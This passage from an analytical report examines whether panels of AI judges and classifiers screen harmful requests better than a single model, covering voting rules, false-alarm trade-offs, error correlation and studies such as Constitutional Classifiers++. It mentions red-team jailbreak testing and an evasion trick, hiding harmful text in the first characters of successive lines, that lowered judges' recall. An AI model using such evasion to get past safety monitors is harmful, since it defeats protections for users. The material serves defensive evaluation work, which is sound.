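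In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models a related task, checking feedback that models had written on students' programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A simple majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the fourteen models voted against it caught 30.9%, but also wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

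### Trading misses for false alarms

In the table, flagging a request on any one vote instead of a majority catches about 3 more harmful requests and adds about 2,400 false alarms. An operator with a single model can make the same kind of trade by lowering the model's threshold, as the *CT0* figures showed. To show that it judges requests better than the single model, a panel has to make fewer errors of both kinds, or catch more harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate, rather than only raise fewer false alarms under a strict rule.

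Grayzel's proof graders show how changing the rule can do little more than change the threshold. The table gives the number of errors on the 1,000 proofs, calculated from the published precision and recall. Here a proof needs enough votes to be labeled "pass", so a bad proof that passes corresponds to a false alarm and a good proof that fails corresponds to a miss.

| Grader | Good proofs failed | Bad proofs passed | F1 |
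|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64 | 63 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 120 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16 | 183 | 0.766 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 30 | 107 | 0.819 |
| All 3 | 76 | 45 | 0.814 |

The majority vote passed fewer bad proofs and failed fewer good ones than GPT-OSS, but neither panel rule beat DeepSeek on both counts. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority let 62 fewer bad proofs pass but failed 46 more good ones, and F1 barely changed. Grayzel had expected unanimity to do best on 600 proofs held back for a final check, but it tied with the other panel rules. All three graders passed 45 of the same bad proofs, compared with about 3 if they had made errors independently at the same rates.

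Over four runs on 200 proofs, the panel's unanimous verdicts gave steadier results than single graders, the one advantage it had that a threshold can't provide.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested how requiring a unanimous vote affects results as the panel grows. They asked open models to write SQL database queries for 82 questions about an online shop. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases. The six models that wrote the best queries then judged all 492 queries they had produced. The researchers tried every possible panel of one to six judges, and a panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

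One "incorrect" vote is enough for the committee to reject a query, so its rule is the same as flagging on any one vote. Wrong queries that the committee accepts are misses, and correct queries that it rejects are false alarms. Ullah and Serwadda scored each committee by Youden's J, which here is recall minus the false-alarm rate.

The best single judges had a J just below 0.4, and some judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. The best committees of two and three did slightly better. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, and J levelled off. Results also depended on which models were in the committee. Committees with the two GPT-OSS models often ranked near the top, while those with weaker query writers tended to rank near the bottom.

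Any unanimous rule will produce part of this pattern. A new judge can only add vetoes, so enlarging a committee can never make it accept more queries, good or bad. Whether J rises depends on the judges. If members are independent and each has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, flagging on any one vote raises the false-alarm rate to 27.1% with three members and 46.9% with six. J falls from 0.80 with one member to 0.73 with three and 0.53 with six. Lenient judges miss more, so adding judges can remove more misses, which would explain the small early gains in the SQL study.

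Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels over a single judge. They tested neither majority voting nor a single judge with a stricter threshold, so the study can't show that the extra judges were worth running.

### Ties and missing verdicts

A panel with an even number of members needs a rule for ties, which determines how many votes flag a request. If a four-member panel treats a 2–2 split as benign, it needs three votes to flag. With the same independent members as before, it then catches 94.8% of harmful requests and raises 37 false alarms in the 10,000-request example. If it treats the split as harmful, two votes are enough, and it catches 99.6% and raises 518 false alarms.

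An odd number of models prevents ties on a yes-or-no question, but ties can still occur when there are more than two labels. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) used nine fine-tuned models to classify German tweets, sometimes into four or six categories. Their system breaks ties in favour of the most common category, which is also the harmless one.

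Missing verdicts can skew a vote count unnoticed. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. Their majority rule required eight "valid" votes out of fourteen, so every missing verdict counted against the feedback. As a result, the rule's estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by up to 14.8%. Repairing the formats cut the share of unusable verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8%. The four-vote rule's estimates hardly changed, because a missing verdict didn't count as a vote to reject.

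Grayzel ran the models again when they gave no readable answer, which happened in under 2% of calls. In the passcode test, Watts and Sokol had another model turn each written verdict into a plain yes or no. A panel that screens requests needs to handle missing verdicts with particular care, because a prompted judge may refuse to discuss a dangerous request at all. Missing verdicts could then be concentrated among harmful requests, and counting them as benign would make the panel miss some of those requests.

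### Running members together or in sequence

Running all the members at once gives the user the fastest answer but takes more memory. Steigerwald and colleagues estimate that nine of their smaller models together need 50–75 GB of graphics memory, while one running alone needs 5–10 GB.

Running the members in sequence also saves calls, since the system can stop as soon as the remaining votes can't change the result, as Watts and Sokol note. For a majority of three, the third member has to run only if the first two disagree. With the independent members of the example, that happens on 18% of requests, so the panel needs 21,800 calls instead of 30,000. Requiring all three votes to flag a request takes about 11,300 calls, because a single "benign" vote decides the label and most requests get one from the first member. Flagging on any one vote takes about 26,900, since a benign request normally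 needs "benign" votes from all three members. Stopping early gives the same labels as running every member, but some users have to wait for three models to run in turn.

Passing only doubtful cases to a second stage, as the *CT0* combination does, can change the labels as well as the cost. Shu used a panel of seven judges as the first stage. When they split 4–3 on a program, the system ran part of the program's test suite and, if the result contradicted the majority, replaced one of the majority's votes. Replacing one vote can't change the verdict when the margin is wider, so checking every program this way would have produced the same verdicts.

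The extra check ran on 16.2% of the programs and raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. That was still lower than the best single judge (87.2%) and the partial tests used alone (87.6%). The panel had made 569 errors before the check. In 370 of them, at least five of the seven judges agreed on the wrong answer, so the check never ran on those programs.

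## What panels achieved on harmful content

In direct tests on harmful content, panels usually beat their average member. They beat their best member less often, and mostly by small margins.

### Prompt attacks on public-service chatbots

The test closest to screening requests comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested five general models prompted to act as judges, alone and in every combination of up to four, on 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were benign prompts picked from the real traffic of public-service chatbots, including blunt instructions that resemble attacks. GPT-4o generated the other 159 by repeatedly revising attacks on such chatbots. The attack labels are therefore based on where a prompt came from rather than on a person's verdict.

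The task overlaps with classifying harmful requests more than the word "attack" suggests, because the judges are instructed to ignore any cover story and flag requests for detailed methods of causing harm. For example, "Explain how phishing works" counts as an attack, but "explain how to identify phishing emails" doesn't.

Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence level, which the researchers convert to a score between 0 and 1. A panel's score is a weighted average of its members' scores. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold on four fifths of the prompts, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every prompt. They chose the thresholds for single judges in the same way, so the comparison with panels is fair.

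| Members | Best combination | F1 | Panels that beat their best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | The same two and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 4 of 5 |

The members of the best panel averaged 0.869 alone, so the panel gained 0.033 on its average member and 0.021 on its best. The 0.021 gain amounts to roughly seven fewer errors in 929 prompts, if the filter catches about 130 of the attacks. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers compared 25 panels on the same prompts and the top score is partly luck. The repeated testing guards against such luck only in the choice of weights.

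Le and colleagues conclude that larger panels are more likely to do worse, because every panel of four scored below the best panel of three drawn from its members. That standard is hard to meet, since a panel of four has to beat the highest of four noisy scores. The larger panels beat their best single member more often than the pairs did (last column). But these panels overlap heavily, so the counts are weak evidence either way.

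A bigger problem is that the study reports only F1 for the panels. Used alone at a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 caught 79% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the 770 benign prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash caught 92% and wrongly flagged 37. Their F1 scores are close, at 0.871 and 0.854, but in the earlier example with 10,000 requests, GPT-5.1 would raise about 39 false alarms and Gemini about 476. A panel that gains 0.02 in F1 could therefore be a much better filter for ordinary traffic or a worse one.

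The best panel needs three calls per prompt and can't give a verdict until Claude Haiku responds, which took 5.9 seconds. GovTech's live service uses a single judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which takes 1.5 seconds and scores 0.843. The researchers suggest pairing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini to label data offline, where speed matters less.

Rewriting the prompt improved scores more reliably than adding models to a panel. The researchers' prompt makes a judge work through the user's intent and then criticise its own draft verdict. It scored higher than the prompt in OpenAI's guardrails library with every model tested, whereas 11 of the 25 panels failed to beat their best member.

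### Three weak judges on models' answers

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested whether small models from different families make a better panel than copies of one model. They gave five open models 5,000 prompts, ranging from ordinary instructions to jailbreaks, and had panels label the answers. They used six judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. They compared all 20 possible three-judge majority-vote panels with three runs of Llama 3.1 8B.

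The table shows percentages. The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels.

| Model that wrote the answers | Mixed: recall | Mixed: false-alarm rate | Mixed: F1 | Three Llamas: recall | Three Llamas: false-alarm rate | Three Llamas: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6 | 3.5 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 5.4 | 46.4 |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4 | 4.7 | 32.5 | 51.4 | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| phi-4 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
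| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 4.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 | 12.9 | 39.4 | 36.6 | 4.8 | 35.3 |

In every row, the panel with the higher recall also has the higher false-alarm rate. A change of threshold would produce the same pattern, so the table can't show whether mixed panels judge better or just flag more or fewer answers. Chen and colleagues argue that on GLM-4-9B the mixed panels didn't gain precision merely by flagging less. But the mixed panels' median recall was six points lower than that of the three Llamas.

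The median precision, recall and F1 also come from different panels. On GLM-4-9B, a panel with the median precision of 52.5% and the median recall of 43.6% would have an F1 of 47.6, above the median F1 of 42.2.

The study doesn't compare any panel with its own best member, and it reports each judge's F1 only as an average over the panels that included it. The closest available comparison is with the panel of three Llamas. Three runs of one model differ only by chance, so their majority verdict should be close to a single Llama's. The median mixed panel had a higher F1 than the three Llamas on two of the five sets of answers, once by only 0.2 points. It had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, a guard model, on four of the five.

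The labels are another weakness. They came from one large model, Qwen3-235B, which got the same instructions as the judges, and one of the six judges was a smaller Qwen. Another model labelled 100 of the answers as a check and agreed on 99. Only nine of those answers were harmful according to either model, so the check provides little evidence about the labels on harmful answers.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a story in which a girl fights a sexist boy, who cries and begs while other girls laugh. All three copies of Llama passed the answer, but in a mixed panel, Qwen and Gemma outvoted Llama and flagged it. A mixed panel is appealing because copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, but it's debatable whether this story was labeled correctly.

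The phi-4 row is closest to ordinary traffic because only about 1% of that model's answers were harmful. Median precision there was 8.6%, nearly the same as the filter's in the worked example.

The share of harmful answers still rose with each additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two, so an operator could send answers with two votes to a reviewer and block those with three. Chen and colleagues recommend the panel for sorting content by risk and say it isn't a complete safeguard. The panel's three small judges together have roughly a tenth of the reference model's parameters.

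### Nine trained voters on German tweets

Steigerwald and colleagues report a stronger result. Their nine-model system came first in all four tasks of GermEval 2026, a competition on classifying tweets from a right-wing extremist network. The tasks were to detect calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence-related content and defamation, and human annotators provided the labels.

The nine voting models form three groups of three. Models in a group share a base model, a training method and a type of training data, and differ only in which four fifths of that data they were trained on. A simple majority of the nine votes decides the panel's verdict.

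No single model's score on the hidden test is available, so a comparison has to use cross-validation on the training data. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category and so gives each category equal weight, however rare. The single-model columns cover ten combinations of base model and training method, with each combination's score averaged over five rounds.

| Task | Average single model | Best single model | Panel, cross-validation | Panel, hidden test |
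|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 85.5 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 64.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Violence | 51.0 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Defamation | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 83.0 |

The panel beat the best single model in all four tasks, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. In each task, the best single model was a fine-tuned Mistral with 128 billion parameters. The panels for violence and defamation used only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so in those two tasks several small models together matched or beat a much larger one.

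These margins probably overstate the panel's advantage, because the researchers chose its members partly by this score. The panel's score is also calculated on all the tweets pooled together, while the single-model scores are averages of separate rounds. This difference in calculation could matter for a category such as glorification of violence, which has only 27 real examples.

The hidden-test scores are also the best of six submissions for each task. For attacks on the democratic order, the submission with the highest cross-validation score got 64.4 on the hidden test, seven points below the winner. For violence, the submission with the highest cross-validation score got 51.1. An operator who chose a panel by cross-validation score would have deployed a weaker one in both cases.

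Training made far more difference than voting. Fine-tuning raised the large Mistral's score by an average of 20 points over its score with the best prompt the researchers found. The whole search used 469 trained models and about 4,000 GPU hours. Running the nine voters one after another takes 6 to 13 seconds per tweet.

### A jury on answers to users with psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) compare a panel with both its best and its average member. They turned 16 published case descriptions into messages from users with delusions or hallucinations and collected responses from four chatbots. Three judges then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help.

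Two people also made all 448 judgements, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. Clinicians helped write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training.

| Judge | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Average of the three | 0.66 |
| Majority of the three | 0.74 |

The majority vote looks clearly better than the average judge, but it did no better than Gemini alone and took three times as many calls. When Qwen and Kimi outvoted Gemini, they seem to have been right about half the time. With only 64 answers, the gap of 0.01 could easily have gone the other way.

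The vote didn't help with a vague question either. Its kappa was 0.34 on whether an answer embellishes a delusion, compared with 0.97 on whether the answer fails to suggest professional help. Reese and colleagues report only kappas, so false-alarm rates can't be compared.

### A text classifier combined with a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic uses to guard Claude models against helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system combines two very different detectors. One is a language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the user's request together with the answer as the guarded model writes it. The other is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the guarded model and turns it into a harm score. The guarded model already produces those numbers, so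 the probe adds very little computation.

The researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. Language models graded the answers for harm against a rubric. The researchers set the threshold for each detector and combination so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, and then counted how many attacks got through.

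The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the fine-tuned Haiku. A weighted average of their scores let through substantially fewer than either alone. Averaging Haiku with a text classifier a third of its size helped only modestly and took more compute than adding the probe.

This is the only test described here that holds false-alarm rates equal, and its result is the clearest. But the researchers chose the mixing weight on the same attacks they used for scoring, though equal weights did nearly as well. The false-alarm rates are also equal only on ordinary chats from WildChat. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a chemistry student might see more false alarms with the probe.

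The deployed system runs the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the fine-tuned Haiku classifier. It combines the two scores only for those exchanges, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The probe alone clears the rest, so the classifier never sees an attack that the probe scores as harmless. This differs from a majority vote among three similar models, where every model reads the same text and any two can outvote the third.

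In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it increased computation by about 1%. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

An earlier version, which used two text classifiers in sequence, had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up fewer than two, so finding only one in the new version doesn't show that it is safer. The new version also refused slightly more production traffic (0.050% against 0.036%). The live figures do support the claim that adding the probe cut computation about eightfold with no visible loss of protection.

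In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an overlapping team, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had earlier tested requests alone. They used a detector that needed little compute to decide which prompts a strong classifier would see. The two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even without averaging the scores. The researchers think the first detector cleared some benign prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged. They warn that the gain might disappear against attackers who learn to fool the first stage.

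### Which differences between members helped

The table sorts the five main tests by what varied between the members.

| What varied | Test | Against the best single model | Against the average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Chen and colleagues | No figure | No figure | Unequal false-alarm rates, labels from one model |
| Model family | Reese and colleagues | −0.01 kappa | +0.08 kappa | Only 64 answers |
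| Model family and size | Le and colleagues | +0.021 F1 (best of 25 panels) | +0.033 F1 | No false-alarm rates for panels |
| Model family, training method and training data | Steigerwald and colleagues | +0.4 to +3.5 points | +1.5 to +7.3 points | Panel chosen partly by the same scores |
| Kind of signal | Cunningham and colleagues | Fewer successful attacks | Fewer successful attacks | Mixing weight tuned on the test attacks |

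None of these tests tried the cheapest option, which would be to vary only the prompt. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, where they gave one model three roles. A critic argues that an answer is unsafe, a defender argues the opposite, and a judge decides after reading both. With this setup, Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.733 on 11,100 answers with human labels. A single GPT-4o judge reached 0.759 at about twice the cost.

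Lin and colleagues also report better results than single prompts to small models of the same size. But their procedure adds a refusal filter and a text-cleaning step, so the improvement may not come entirely from the roles. The critic and defender also respond to each other, so the method is a debate rather than a set of separate votes.

Combining models from different companies had mixed results. In the Singapore test, the best pair consisted of two OpenAI models. All seven panels that included both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5.1 alone, compared with three of the seven that included GPT-5.1 without GPT-5 mini. Pairing Claude Haiku with either Gemini model lowered F1 by about 0.02 to 0.03 below Haiku's score alone. OpenAI's judges may have had an advantage, since another OpenAI model wrote the attacks. Even so, whether a model comes from a different company is a poor guide to whether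 adding it will help.

Training some voters on different data helped in one version of a GermEval task and hurt in another. The winning panel for attacks on the democratic order included three voters trained only on tweets containing criticism or attacks, without those labelled "nothing". Their verdicts agreed with those of the other two groups barely more than by chance, and they changed the outcome on 71% of the tweets where the other six voters were split. The panel's gain over the best single model was also largest on this task, though two of its three groups also used the 128-billion-parameter Mistral.

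A voter that disagrees with the rest of a panel is useful only if it is right often enough when it disagrees. In an earlier submission, voters with the same restricted training but an 8-billion-parameter base model flagged too much. The panel that included them scored 64.4, while a simple six-voter panel without such specialists scored 66.9.

Anthropic's test is the best evidence that the kind of signal matters. The probe and the two text classifiers learned from the same sort of data, and the probe's training labels came from another Claude-based classifier. Even so, the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku ranked the attacks less alike than the two text classifiers did. The extra information seems to come from reading the guarded model's internal activations. An operator who can reach a model only through a company's API can't see those activations, and has to find useful differences among models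 that all read the same text.

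## How shared training makes models fail together

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from the same safety data, so they can all mislabel the same request. If every model on a panel of five has learned to treat "kill" as a sign of violence, their five votes on a programmer's question about killing a child process provide no more information than one.

### Error correlation and raw agreement

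Two models can agree often while rarely making the same mistakes. Suppose each labels 90% of requests correctly and their errors are independent. Their raw agreement, the share of requests they label the same way, will be 82%, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

Error correlation measures whether the mistakes fall on the same items. Score each model 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. The correlation between the two sets of scores, known as the phi coefficient, is:

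r = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The value is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same items.

Measuring how strongly two models' errors are correlated requires reference labels, because the same rate of agreement can imply different correlations depending on how accurate the models are. If two models each err on 10% of items, 82% agreement corresponds to an error correlation of 0, and 90% agreement to 0.44. The pairs of models in Oesterling and colleagues' test gave the same label to 80–90% of answers. If each of those models were right 90% of the time, some pairs would share no more errors than chance predicts, and others would share many more.

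An operator should calculate the correlation between models' errors separately for harmful and benign requests. The models may miss the same harmful requests but raise false alarms on different benign ones. Because ordinary traffic is mostly benign, a single correlation across all requests would mostly reflect the false alarms.

### From correlation to effective votes

The effective number of votes translates a correlation into a panel size. If n independent votes each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r instead, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of independent votes whose average would be equally variable:

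effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine members with an average correlation of 0.44 therefore count as 9/4.52, or about two, independent members. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so with this correlation even a thousand members would count as fewer than 2.3.

The formula describes how variable an average is, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. To estimate that accuracy, it helps to know how the shared errors arise. Suppose three members each err on 10% of items, and all three err together on 6% of items. Each member's other errors, on 4% of all items, fall within the remaining 94%, so each member errs on about 4.3% of those items. If these other errors are independent, a majority errs on about 0.5% of the remaining items. The panel's total error rate is then about 6.5%, compared with 2.8% if all errors were independent.

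The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, assuming that misses and false alarms both follow this pattern.

| Panel | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 10% | 990 | 8.3% |
| Majority of 3, independent errors | 97.2% | 2.8% | 277 | 26.0% |
| Majority of 3, with 6% shared errors | 93.5% | 6.5% | 643 | 12.7% |
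| Very large panel, with 6% shared errors | 94% | 6% | 594 | 13.7% |

Five members would err on about 6.1% of items, and adding more similar members cannot bring the rate below 6%. The error correlation in this example is 0.57, so the three members count as 1.4 effective votes. The panel still removes about a third of the single model's false alarms. Removing many more would require enough members that get some of the shared 6% right to win the vote on those items.

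### Nine judges on four tests

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For each of these three tests, Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled and treated the majority answer as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two answers to a prompt. Some of these prompts were harmful or looked harmful, but the models did not label requests as harmful or benign in any of the four tests.

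| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The figure of 0.44 for nine members comes from RewardBench. On MNLI, the main test, the majority vote beat the average judge by about 4.5 points but the best judge by only 0.2, which is within the margin of error. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the majority vote.

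All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, since a unanimous answer was wrong 9.1% of the time rather than about 0.02%.

Some items are harder than others, and that alone makes judges' errors coincide. To measure this effect, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so little of it came from the kind of difficulty that makes humans disagree. An item can still be easy for people and hard for every model, and the test doesn't rule that out. The cause hardly matters to an operator, because the panel fails on the item either way.

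Some of the shared "errors" are also debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Debatable items don't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

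Which judges were on the panel mattered more than how many there were. The three least correlated judges had 1.95 effective votes on MNLI, nearly as many as all nine. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched Claude's and GPT-4o's, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Kohli also estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tests with human labels, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours the people, because the correct answers came from the same annotators. For the estimate, Kohli also draws each label at random from an item's pool of 100, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

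### Developer, architecture and accuracy

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of which models err together. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also includes 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions.

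On Helm's exam questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

This measure doesn't work for screening. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong always give the same label, so every pair would score 100%. The measure also leaves out how often the models err on the same items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that includes this. It divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For any two members of the invented panel with 6% shared errors, the result is 45%, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

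Kim and colleagues tested what predicts whether two models will agree on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 points. Two models on Helm that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

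The link with accuracy is a problem for panels because operators want accurate members. But part of the link may come from the tests. Many questions have one especially tempting wrong option, and a few have the wrong answer marked as correct. A strong model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so these questions probably account for more of its remaining errors. One check suggests that faulty answer keys aren't the main cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

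Later studies give less support to the idea that models from the same company are much more alike. In Kohli's main test, pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. The small models that estimated quantities weren't clearly more correlated within families either. These studies included far fewer models than Kim and colleagues' study, so a difference of a few points would easily go undetected. Still, an operator who picks one model per company shouldn't expect independent votes.

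Two other studies compare leading companies' models directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations overstate how similarly the models reason, because when nobody can foresee an event, every forecaster who gives it a probability of 50% makes the same error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model tended to be confident. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence, but it is worrying for systems that send only doubtful cases to a reviewer, since they could miss such errors.

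### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Their majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

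Majority voting beat the average model by a wide margin, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't help. The published group averages imply a mean score of about 0.745 for individual models. A majority vote of fifteen models with that accuracy would score about 0.98 if their errors were independent, so shared errors eliminated more than half of the possible gain. The spread in ability also hurt the vote, because the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

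Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer them. The figure is almost no evidence for this, because if all fifteen models had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of questions.

The finding that models group by ability rather than by company also needs careful interpretation, because the grouping is based on raw agreement. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, while two that are each right 60% of the time will both be right on 36%. The grouping would look much the same even if no two models shared errors beyond chance.

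Some of the shared mistakes also came from problems with the questions. There were five questions that no model answered correctly. One relied on a document the models hadn't received, and another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

### How models could learn the same mistake about harm

Models share errors on exam questions and sentence pairs, but these results are little help in identifying what causes errors in screening requests. There are at least five plausible causes, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

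A common base model is the best-supported explanation for shared failures. Developers often make a guard model by training an existing model further, and the guard may keep that model's gaps. If the base model never learned a slang name for a drug, two guards built from it may both pass a request that uses the name. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on exam questions. In addition to an overall effect of architecture, they found that two Llama models, one a version of the other that also reads images, gave the same answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

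Overlapping pretraining text could make models weak in the same languages. A model trained on little Tamil may miss a threat written in Tamil, and most other models will have been trained on little Tamil too. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 guard and general models on requests in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, with labels checked by people. It scored the models from 0 to 100 by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On general safety topics, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. The drops were similar on two sets of requests about local culture, and Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores on all three sets.

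This supports the idea of a common weakness, although some models' scores dropped more than others. On the general topics, Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6, while Gemma 3 27B fell only from 89.3 to 87.5. Average scores can't show whether the models fail on the same Tamil requests. If they fail on different ones, a vote could correct many of the errors.

Disguised text may expose similar gaps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Judges the Judges?* that hiding harmful Chinese text in the first characters of successive lines lowered recall for all seven of the answer judges they tested. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models made correlated choices on random strings, which suggests that models may also share arbitrary habits.

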